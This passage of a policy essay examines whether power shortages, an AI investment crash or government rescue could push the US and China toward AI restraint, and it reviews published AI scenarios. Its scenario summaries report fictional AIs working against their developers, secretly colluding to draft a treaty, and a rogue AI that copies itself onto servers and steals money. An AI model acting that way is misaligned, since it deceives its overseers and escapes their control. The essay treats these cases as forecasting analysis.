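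Utility Dive reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas halted new data-centre connections on 3 August until the grid operator, ERCOT, has audited the roughly 300 proposals in its queue, and that ERCOT intends to finish the audit by 10 December. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research company, that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised investors to check which of their contracts allow termination if a connection comes late. In September Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, also voted to pause new applications, according to a headline from the trade publication DCD.

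There is no national moratorium, though Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025. All these measures are unilateral. Voters in Ohio wanted lower bills and less noise, and none of the bans depends on what China does.

### China's electricity

China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and is adding supply much faster. The American figures below come mainly from the EIA, including its *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), and the Chinese ones from official statistics.

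| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | About 1,300 GW | About 3,890 GW |
| New capacity in a year | 86 GW (planned for 2026) | About 540 GW (2025) |
| Electricity used in 2025 | 4,195 billion kWh | About 10,400 billion kWh |
| Yearly growth in use | About 75 billion kWh (2026 forecast) | About 500 billion kWh (2025) |

The capacity figures exaggerate the gap a little. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce far less over a year than they would at full output. The same is true of the American additions, more than a quarter of which are batteries that only store power. Growth in electricity use is a better measure, and China's use grew in 2025 by the equivalent of 57 GW running day and night. Factories and homes took most of this, but a few more gigawatts for AI would add little to the total.

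Spare electricity also helps China cope with its shortage of good chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system launched in 2025, offered more total computing power than Nvidia's comparable product but drew about four times as much electricity, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The extra consumption is tolerable where power is plentiful. An American company with spare chips but too little electricity has no equally easy way to make up the shortfall.

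The United States is therefore held back by a shortage of power and China by a shortage of chips, which does not meet Huntington's condition that both rivals tire together. American officials can hope that China will stay short of chips, and Chinese officials can hope that American voters will keep blocking data centres, so both sides have a reason to wait instead of bargaining. The obvious trade, American chips for Chinese electrical transformers, would speed up AI development in both countries.

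### From shortage to restraint

If electricity slowed the build-out in both the United States and China, each might feel less need to hurry, and a pause like Gan's could last longer. So far there is evidence of a slowdown only in the United States. In July, the EIA forecast that the country would use 4,399 billion kWh of electricity in 2027, according to *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* (Disavino, 2026). By September, after Texas had paused connections, the forecast was 4,349 billion, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The difference equals nearly 6 GW running all year, though other revisions may explain part of it. A slowdown in the United States alone mostly gives China time to catch up.

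Companies can also build abroad, as they already do. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Building abroad moves construction without slowing the race, and it would complicate any later agreement because inspectors would also need the host country's permission.

There is equally good evidence that companies will generate their own power. Elon Musk's xAI ran its Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines it brought to the site. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner is restarting for the purpose. In June 2026 PJM began matching large users with companies willing to build plants for them, often under contracts of ten years or more. Private generation lets companies get around an electricity shortage by spending more, which they can afford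 for now, but they still have to wait for turbines.

Governments have responded to shortages mainly by finding more power. The US Energy Department has ordered coal plants to stay open and defended the orders in court, according to headlines in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM plans to connect data centres sooner if they agree to cut their use when supply is tight, and wants a special auction to fill its shortfall. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that grid operators can seek federal authority in an emergency to move data centres onto backup generators. None of these measures is meant to restrain AI. In principle, authorities that can switch off a data centre for an afternoon could also enforce a longer pause, though this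 is conjecture.

An agreement to cap the power that AI may use is conjecture too, since there is no sign that the United States and China have discussed one. Such a cap is attractive because electricity use is much easier to observe than software. A stolen or secretly improved model can fit on a few hard drives, but a one-gigawatt data centre, like a battleship, is very hard to hide. It needs high-voltage lines, a large substation and cooling equipment that releases nearly all the energy it uses as heat. Satellites can photograph the construction and detect the heat, and the utility keeps records of the load.

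However, an electricity meter cannot show whether chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Training can also account for a small share of the total. The illustrative run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier took 69 million chip-hours. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the run takes about 97 million kWh, or 45 MW for three months. That is below New York's 50 MW threshold, and a country could hide it within an aluminium smelter's demand. A cap would work better against thousands of copies of a model running at once than against a single training run.

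Efficiency gains would make the cap less restrictive every year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and new chips do about 40 per cent more computing per watt each year, the same electricity would support more than eight times as much effective computing after one year. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. The actual gain would be somewhat smaller, because research also uses power and a company has to buy the new chips.

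Equal limits on electricity would allow the United States more computing than China, because American chips do more computing per watt. China would probably demand a higher ceiling for itself, and the United States would object that Chinese chips will improve. Britain and the United States had much the same argument about cruisers at Geneva in 1927.

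## What a collapse in AI investment would do

Investors can withdraw their money from all data centres at once, whereas electricity shortages delay them one site at a time. A crash would hurt American AI companies badly, and some campaigners hope it would also make governments willing to restrain AI. It would probably not lead to an agreement with China, because the lost funding would be mainly American and the US government might replace some of it.

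### How a bust could begin

In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) describe how faltering AI investment and profits could disappoint investors and bring down share prices across the industry. Higher interest rates on government bonds could also lower share prices, since they make distant profits worth less today.

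Losses could then spread through circular financing, in which AI companies invest in or lend to one another and receive orders in return. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which orders $10 billion of chips. While the boom lasts, the chipmaker reports higher sales and its stake gains value. If the developer runs short of cash, the chipmaker loses both the next order and much of its investment. Vamvakidis and Wu count 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue.

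The first to fail would probably be companies with heavy debts and few customers. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reports that the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record in October, and that the stress was worst for data centres that depend on future revenue. Dimauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, names CoreWeave and Oracle among the borrowers that worried investors. A high price for this insurance is a warning, but it doesn't necessarily mean that buyers expect a default, because banks that have lent to Oracle may buy it only to limit their exposure.

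AI developers could hold out longer. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic's cash and available credit would last about two years even with no revenue, though its compute bills are due to rise and lenders might withdraw the credit. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are safer still because they have other profitable businesses. But they are counting on orders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would build less if those orders looked doubtful.

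In the IMF's scenario for an AI slump, world output is 1.1 per cent lower by 2028 and American output 1.8 per cent lower, according to CFi.CN's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026), a Chinese news report. That would be painful but much milder than the financial crisis of 2008. Banks might make it worse, since in a broader IMF stress test, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

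Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in November that the world economy was "standing on one leg", meaning AI (Wilkins, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, 2026). Days later she said she saw no major correction yet but expected "perhaps a little bit more" (EconoTimes, *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise*, 2026). The Bank of England had warned of a "sharp correction" in technology shares a year earlier, and S&P's negative outlook on Meta's credit rating shows that the worry extends even to strong borrowers.

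### The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002

In 1996 a new law opened American telephone markets to more competition. Over the next five years, telecoms companies spent more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, on fibre-optic cable and other equipment. The telecoms company WorldCom spread a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, and many believed it. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was doubling only about once a year. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so each new cable could carry far more than its builders had planned.

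The telecoms boom also had circular financing. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans by 2000. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost a customer and most of the money it had lent Winstar. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. By then telecoms companies had cut about half a million jobs and their shares had lost roughly $2 trillion in value. American telecoms investment halved between 2000 and 2003.

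The fibre-optic cables remained in place after the telecom crash. By common estimates, less than 5 per cent of American fibre was carrying traffic in 2002, and the price of bandwidth fell by about 90 per cent over the next few years. New owners bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build and could charge less because they did not have the old debts. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost more than $2 billion to build. Internet traffic grew throughout the crash, and YouTube and Netflix later sent their video over the cheap capacity.

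An AI crash could likewise make computing cheap for whoever survived it. CoreWeave, originally a cryptocurrency miner, got started by buying graphics chips from failed competitors after the cryptocurrency market crashed in 2018. But chips lose their value much faster than cables. If new chips do 40 per cent more computing per watt each year, a chip installed in 2026 will do less than a fifth as much per watt as a new one in 2031. The leftover capacity would therefore be most useful in the first two or three years after a crash, which is also when campaigners hope to win restrictions.

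### The case that there is no bubble

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying he sees something "very different" from a bubble. He sells the chips, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself, but the comparison with telecoms supports him. Most fibre was unused when the telecoms crash came, whereas AI companies are short of chips, and Anthropic has been paying extra to rent compute at short notice. Anthropic's revenue also grew about twelvefold in a year, whereas the twelvefold growth WorldCom claimed was fictitious.

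In December 2025, Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, cited a plateau in the performance of language models as one reason to expect a bust. That argument is now out of date, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

Investors can lose heavily even if AI succeeds. In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Leicht points out that many AI investments depend on futures that exclude one another. Some investors are betting that a few places, such as the United Arab Emirates, will run AI models for the whole world, while others are betting that every country will want its own data centres. If developers such as OpenAI capture most of the profits, little will be left for the companies that build products on their models, and vice versa. As it becomes clear which bets have failed, their backers will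 sell, and nervous investors elsewhere may follow.

On this evidence, a crash among the weaker and more indebted companies is more likely than a collapse of the whole industry.

### How much AI research would slow

A half-built data centre would pass to its lenders. They could probably sell it if it already had a grid connection, but a site without one might be worth little more than the land. Bankrupt companies' chips would go to competitors or to companies that rent them out.

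Leicht expects the leading developers to lose some staff but keep many of their best researchers, who care more about the work than the money. This may be optimistic, since many of these researchers are paid partly in shares and have never worked through a slump. He also thinks investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute. Those commitments are less firm than they look because of contracts such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, which either side can cancel on ninety days' notice.

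Tadepalli's formula roughly estimates the effect on research. Suppose research compute would have doubled every year, but a crash halves the first year's purchases and keeps them at that level. Suppose also that the number of researchers stays the same and no chips wear out.

| Years after the crash | Compute if the boom had continued | Compute after the crash | Research speed compared with the boom |
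|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 88% |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 73% |
| 3 | 800 | 250 | 59% |

By the third year, research would be running at only three-fifths of the speed it would have reached without the crash. It would still be about 50 per cent faster than before the crash, because the companies would have two and a half times as much compute. Even if they bought no more chips, research would continue at its pre-crash speed until the existing ones wore out. Layoffs would slow it further, but developers that lost customers could move the chips that had served them to research.

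Falling share prices alone may have little effect. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Would a crash open the way to restraint?

In October 2024 a user called Remmelt argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, that an AI crash was the best chance of restricting AI. Remmelt expected that executives would lose political influence as funding dried up and journalists turned on their companies. Artists, workers, environmentalists and others with grievances against the industry could then push through limits on compute and data, along with stricter liability for harm. A user called huw, replying that year to another forum question, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, suggested using the lull in lobbying to secure international treaties as well.

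Remmelt has changed position several times on how likely a crash is. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Remmelt thought a crash was less likely because of the new administration's ties to technology investors, but still put the chance at 80 per cent or more. In April 2025, Remmelt expected the bubble to burst by 2027 (*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, 2025). Remmelt also made a bet with another forum member that depended partly on the revenue of AI companies, and later cut the estimated chance of winning from a quarter to an eighth because it had become hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. Remmelt still thought investment could slump even if those customers stayed.

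Public support for limits is the part of the argument with the best evidence. Voters rejected data centres in almost every local ballot in November 2026, while the boom was still going. Leicht also expects a crash to strengthen populist opposition to AI, although he fears this because politicians could use the crash as an excuse to ignore serious claims about the technology. Popular anger is mostly about jobs, electricity bills and copyright. Rules on these would make some AI products more expensive but would not necessarily stop anyone from training a more powerful model for the armed forces.

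It is less clear that the companies would lose influence. They would have less to spend on lobbying, but governments also listen to large employers in trouble. The 2008 financial crisis offers Remmelt some encouragement, because Congress tightened financial regulation with the Dodd-Frank Act two years after authorising $700 billion to rescue the deeply unpopular banks. But the new rules dealt with the harm that the banks had just done. After an AI crash, the obvious harm would be lost savings, so Congress might regulate lending to data centres but not AI models.

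A crash could also make people less afraid of AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made an early version of this argument in 2024, warning that people who had urged caution could look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and that new policies might be harder to pass for some years. AI safety groups could also lose funding, because many of their donors' fortunes rise and fall with technology shares. He thought a crash might delay powerful AI modestly, which would partly offset the damage.

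Leicht applies the point to policymakers. Most experts on advanced AI earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected, and officials who kept notes of their meetings with these experts would treat a crash as proof that the experts were wrong. He thinks the AI companies have the most credibility to lose, since they made the most optimistic public predictions. Proposals to prevent a catastrophe would suffer too, because they often assume that AI will soon become very powerful. He advises experts who made such predictions to keep quiet for a while rather than explain that they had predicted progress, not profits. Remmelt accepts that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, so he wants campaigners to concentrate on other harms. That might work for domestic law, but a government has little reason to negotiate with China over a technology it thinks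 has failed.

This objection was stronger when Todd and Leicht wrote than it is now. Officials in 2026 can judge AI by what it does as well as by what experts predict. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70 per cent of this year's cases of attackers exploiting a software flaw, the software's makers had almost no time to fix it first. That is more than double the share in 2021. AI probably did not cause all of the increase, but a fall in share prices would not stop the attacks.

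The hope for a treaty is weakest where it depends on China slowing down too. Chatham House expects American companies to respond to a crash by raising prices and looking for defence contracts. Chinese companies, with more varied funding and cheaper models, could then take over much of the world market, especially in poorer countries. The telecoms crash is some evidence for this. Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel never recovered, and about a decade later China's Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, though it also had low prices and help from state banks. A crash would hurt China by reducing its exports and leaving its developers fewer new American models to learn from, but China would still be catching up.

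If AI investment collapsed, Washington might want a pause more than Beijing did. Chinese officials would probably see an American offer as an attempt to keep a lead that the United States could no longer pay for, much as the Germans saw Britain's naval proposals before 1914. Chatham House thinks the United States might respond to a crash with new controls on chip exports, which would make talks harder.

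### Rescue and state takeover

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the loans that pay for AI chips, under which taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' losses if OpenAI could not pay. She withdrew the word within hours. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised no federal bailout, saying that other companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

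Neither denial settled the matter. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, says OpenAI had also written to the White House asking for tax credits and loans. Later that month Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". His first argument works if one company fails while the others are healthy, but not if circular financing brings several down together.

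Since then the discussion has turned to government ownership. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. The following month Abdullahi (2026) described the conflict of interest a government faces when it both owns and regulates a company, in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A gift of shares would give the government a reason to protect the company's value, though it would not be a rescue, because the company would get no money.

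People on both the left and the right oppose a bailout. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse one. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, think Democrats could build a lasting majority by opposing one. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks them to rule out public money in all circumstances. From the right, Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, accuses Republicans of leading a drift towards treating data centres as too big to fail. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington.

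Such opposition may not last through a real crisis. The House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Governments can also help companies in less visible ways than a bailout, such as tax credits, cheap loans or defence contracts.

Karthik Tadepalli commented on the April 2025 post that competition with China would lead almost any American government to support its AI companies. Remmelt disagreed, but promised to reconsider if military contracts grew or public funding reached the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act. Neither change has been large enough to settle the argument. The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies in the summer of 2025 were worth at most $200 million each.

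Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt and inflation leave governments much less room to support their economies than in past crises. The United States could hardly replace all private investment in AI, since the hyperscalers' forecast spending for 2027 exceeds the defence budget, but it could afford to keep one leading developer going. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $70 billion a year, including the cost of serving its customers. That total is about 7 per cent of what the United States spends on its armed forces.

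A rescue of this kind could turn a commercial race into one between governments. Company boards now decide how much to spend, and their companies must eventually make a profit. Officials running a rescued company would care more about military uses and about staying ahead of China. They could also keep paying long after private investors would have given up, as Soviet leaders did in the arms race for about a quarter of a century. A government that had justified the rescue as a way to beat China would find it awkward to propose a joint pause soon afterwards. Beijing would have good reason to treat the company as part of the American armed forces and to spend more in response.

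Public ownership would remove one obstacle to an agreement, though, which is that bondholders cannot negotiate with China. A treasury secretary whose budget included heavy spending on AI would have a reason to seek a treaty. A government that owned a developer could also order it to halt a training run or admit inspectors.

Governments have used this kind of power. In 2009 the Obama administration forced out the head of General Motors as a condition of further aid, before the Treasury took about 60 per cent of the company. But a government may lose this power once a rescued company recovers. In June 2009 ten large banks repaid $68 billion to the Treasury, partly to escape its limits on executives' pay.

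## Why AI scenarios rarely have rivals negotiate over cost

In the best-known AI scenarios, the United States and China negotiate because of frightening incidents, fear of losing or the threat of war, but never because the race has become too expensive. In one scenario, American investors stop funding the race, and it fades without an agreement. Leaving out agreements driven by cost is partly reasonable, since they would need several doubtful things to happen at once. But most scenario writers also assume that AI powerful enough to be dangerous will pay for itself, and it may not.

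### AI 2027 and Plan A

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival to superintelligence. Money is never short in this scenario. AI companies' revenue triples during 2025, while spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion. OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion by then and $10 trillion by February 2028.

The story splits in October 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against them. In one ending, a committee of officials and executives votes to slow down, and the company returns to a weaker model that it can understand. OpenBrain loses its lead, but the president makes its American competitors sell it most of their compute, which leaves it with five times as much as China.

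By December China fears that the American lead will become permanent. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the proposed verification.

In AI 2027, the United States and China reach a treaty in July 2028, but their AI systems arrange it. The Chinese model, whose goals secretly give no weight to China's interests, negotiates directly with the American one, and they draft a public version that gives both governments most of what they want. By October, American growth is "stratospheric" and tax revenue is rising just as fast. In the other ending, which yfgit2012 (2025) summarises on a Chinese blog, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, when both have large stocks of advanced weapons, and this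 also turns out to be a bargain between the AIs.

Cost comes up only once in the negotiations. Switching off all the AI chips would be the easiest limit to verify, but Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "extremely costly" because so much compute would stand idle. They don't consider the cost of continuing the race.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the American government does what the group recommends.

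China still has to behave believably in a scenario. Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains the bargain in *Introducing Plan A*. A series of alarming advances, which he calls "Mythos moments", convinces Washington that it is losing control of events. The name comes from the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws caused alarm in April 2026. China shares some of Washington's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

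After the deal, output growth reaches about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, and governments agree to limit it to one doubling a year. Every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Plan A gives the two governments a financial reason to keep an agreement, but not to seek one. Each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says this makes the reasons to keep the deal stronger every year, because a breakdown would set both economies back further. Verification is cheap by comparison, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

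### Two scenarios in which money runs short

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in July by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five possible futures. The one called the Plateau comes closest to economic exhaustion. In that scenario, developers use up the good training data, a trade war raises the cost of American data centres, and investors lose interest. By late 2026, companies can no longer train ever-larger models.

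The United States and China do not negotiate over any of this. Their relations stay tense, but officials in both countries conclude that AI won't give either a decisive military advantage, so it becomes one priority among many. In Huntington's terms, the race peters out. In one ending, the leading company's last big training run disappoints and technology shares collapse. In the other, the run succeeds, and criminals carry out cyberattacks using a similar model that its developer had released openly. In 2028 the attacks lead the United States, the European Union and China to pass matching laws against publishing large models. Even these common rules have nothing to do with the shortage of money.

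*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the investment research firm Citrini Research in February 2026, imagines a different kind of crash. AI works so well that companies dismiss large numbers of office workers. The workers spend less, borrowers default, American unemployment passes 10 per cent and share prices fall by more than a third. But companies keep buying AI because it costs less than the people it replaces, so the crash doesn't slow the race. The crisis also makes restraint harder to win support for. When politicians propose taxing compute to help the unemployed, opponents warn that this would give China the lead.

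### Other scenarios and wargames

AI development is better funded in the other four scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate a very profitable industry and China can't keep up, so there is little to negotiate. In Take-off, self-improving AI earns enough to justify ever more investment, and there is no slowdown up to early 2028.

In the Diplomacy scenario, a rogue AI called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000. The theft is small, but it frightens the public, and governments hold a summit in Washington. In 2029 a developer warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe. The American and Chinese presidents then agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models but allow research to continue.

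This agreement restricts what companies can sell while leaving them to pay for research. Developers could still sell their older models, but investors would presumably hesitate to fund new ones that nobody could buy. Özcan and colleagues don't discuss this likely financial problem, and in one ending American and Chinese research keeps accelerating until 2031.

In the Arms Race scenario, the United States and China run secret AI programmes. In July 2028 China, which is falling behind, proposes a pause on military AI and links it to Taiwan. The United States refuses because it could not verify the pause. One ending is war. In the other, the danger of nuclear war during a standoff forces the two sides into a truce. To help settle the terms, China lifts tariffs and guarantees supplies of minerals, and the United States promises no further chip controls.

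Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and leads by a wide margin, and in the second it doesn't and China catches up. The paper argues that safety talks with China would go best if America had a large lead. It mentions money as an American strength, a "colossal capital advantage" over Chinese developers that lack the revenue to compete. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it would gain commercially from tighter controls on its Chinese rivals. China could also distrust such talks for the same reason that Germany distrusted Britain's naval proposals before 1914.

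Wargames might produce more surprises, because players can do things that no author planned. Kokotajlo says his group has run about 100. In a fair number of them, though not most, the United States and China agree to a radical global shutdown of AI, but usually too late, often after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue.

Intelligence Rising is a similar game in which players represent governments and AI companies. In 2024 its organisers reported the lessons of 43 sessions over four years. The main ones were that races are destabilising, that much depends on international cooperation, that corporate and national interests clash, and that AI can change suddenly. None of these concerned running out of money. An exercise published in 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, could hardly have produced such a lesson, because its participants play senior American officials who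 are already responding to a wave of cyberattacks by AI.

| Scenario or exercise | What brings rivals to talk | When | Part that money plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | China's fear of a permanent American lead, then the AIs themselves | December 2027 (no deal), July 2028 (treaty) | Growth is enormous |
| AI 2027, race ending | A military standoff and AI advisers | 2029 | Robots are transforming the economy |
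| Plan A | Alarming advances and China's fear of losing | 2029 | Makes the deal costly to break |
| Plateau | No talks about the race, only common rules after cyberattacks in one ending | 2028 | Investment dries up and the race fades |
| Big AI | No talks | – | AI is very profitable |
| Diplomacy | A rogue AI, then a developer's warning | 2028–29 | High returns speed up development |
| Arms Race | China's fear of losing, then a nuclear standoff in one ending | From July 2028 | Trade terms form part of the truce |
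| Take-off | No talks by early 2028 | – | Investment pays off |
| Anthropic's scenarios | A large American lead makes talks more productive | By 2028 | Helps America to lead |
| Citrini Research | No talks | – | AI causes a crash, but sales continue |
| AI Futures Project wargames | Often a rogue superintelligence | Usually too late | None reported |
| Intelligence Rising | Depends on the players | Varies | Not a main lesson |
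| RAND exercise | An AI cyberattack | Immediately | None |

The Plateau is the only partial exception, since a shortage of money helps end the race. These scenarios are a small sample of well-known work, and there may be others in which rivals bargain over cost.

### The real calls for a slowdown in 2026

People who called for a slowdown in 2026 also gave safety as a reason. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. In September the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the American and Chinese governments to discuss the idea so that humans would keep control of AI. The case for Plan A reported in Axios's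 *First look* (2026) covered loss of control, concentrated power, lost jobs and governments having too little time to respond.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, a developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

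David Sacks, by then an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Anthropic, with about $895 billion of commitments, might also have a financial motive for wanting everyone to slow down, but there is no direct evidence of this. A wait of 60 to 90 days would save it little, because its rent would still be due.

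The silence about cost is weak evidence that cost doesn't matter, however. A company that can't afford to race has good reason not to say so, because that would frighten its lenders. Chile and Russia both worried about this in 1898. If cost pressure does push AI companies towards restraint, they will probably still talk about safety rather than cost.

Voters are more open about money, but they complain about electricity bills and care little whether Microsoft or the Treasury can afford the race. By August, only Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna among the Democrats' potential presidential candidates had expressed support for a pause on data centres, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

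### Why cost is missing

Some scenario writers openly assume that AI will pay for itself. In Take-off, Özcan and colleagues start by assuming that infrastructure investments "pay off spectacularly". Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. He notes that Anthropic would have revenue of $10 trillion in two years if its recent growth continued, though he doesn't expect it to. He thinks that even a company growing at OpenAI's slower rate, tripling its revenue every year, would earn enough by the early 2030s to suggest that AI could do most human work.

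The assumption that an AI race makes both sides richer largely explains why scenarios rarely have rivals negotiate over cost, since such a race can't exhaust them. But the revenue has to arrive before the loans fall due, and a company that correctly forecasts AI revenue for 2032 could still run out of cash in 2028. S&P Global Ratings doesn't expect the hyperscalers' free cash flow to recover until 2029, the year of the deal in Plan A.

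The short timescale of the stories is probably another reason, though this is an inference. A writer who expects superintelligence by 2030 can't fit in an economic decline as slow as the Soviet Union's. In AI 2027, only nine months pass between the decision to slow down and the treaty, and in Plan A, the deal comes about three years after publication.

AI scenarios cover short periods, which explains why they rarely include slow economic exhaustion. That is a poor reason to leave out a credit crisis, because credit can fail much faster, as Argentina and Chile found.

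A financial bust would also delay the technology that the scenarios are about. Alexander comes close to saying this when he writes that if AI will only produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and Plan A hardly matters. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should reject the plan. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement wrote that such a person has no reason to want a deal with China. None of them says that this is why the scenarios contain no bust, but it is a natural inference, because someone who wants to warn the public about superintelligence will not write a story in which investors lose interest first.

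Private funding can't be the main reason scenarios leave out negotiation over cost. If shareholders pay for the race, presidents don't notice the burden and have no reason to negotiate over it. This describes the real United States well, but no scenario writer gives it as a reason. In AI 2027, China nationalises its AI research from mid-2026, and in the Arms Race scenario, the American government owns the secret data centres. Officials in both stories are paying for at least part of the race, yet nobody complains about the budget.

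Finally, writers may prefer catalysts that justify the agreement they have in mind. After an AI breaks out of its developer's control, negotiators have an obvious reason to demand safety tests and inspections. High costs give them a reason to build less, but not to check whether the models are honest. Özcan and colleagues state that a crisis starts the cooperation in Diplomacy, and Kokotajlo gives loss of control, concentrated power and war as the reasons to sign Plan A. It is an inference that they chose these catalysts for the terms they lead to. The inference is more convincing for Plan A, which is meant to persuade, than for AI 2027, which says it was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next.

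AI scenarios rarely have rivals negotiate over cost, mostly because scenario writers assume AI will be profitable and want to write about superintelligence. These reasons reinforce each other, since the same growth in ability that makes AI frightening is supposed to make it profitable.

### The case for leaving cost out

Scenario writers have to leave some possibilities out, and the evidence supports omitting negotiations over cost. The United States and China aren't exhausting their resources at the same time, so if American funding failed, China could wait rather than negotiate.

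A deal made to save money might not last either, because better algorithms would make AI cheaper and remove the financial reason for restraint just as the systems became more capable. A battleship treaty didn't have this problem, because battleships kept getting more expensive.

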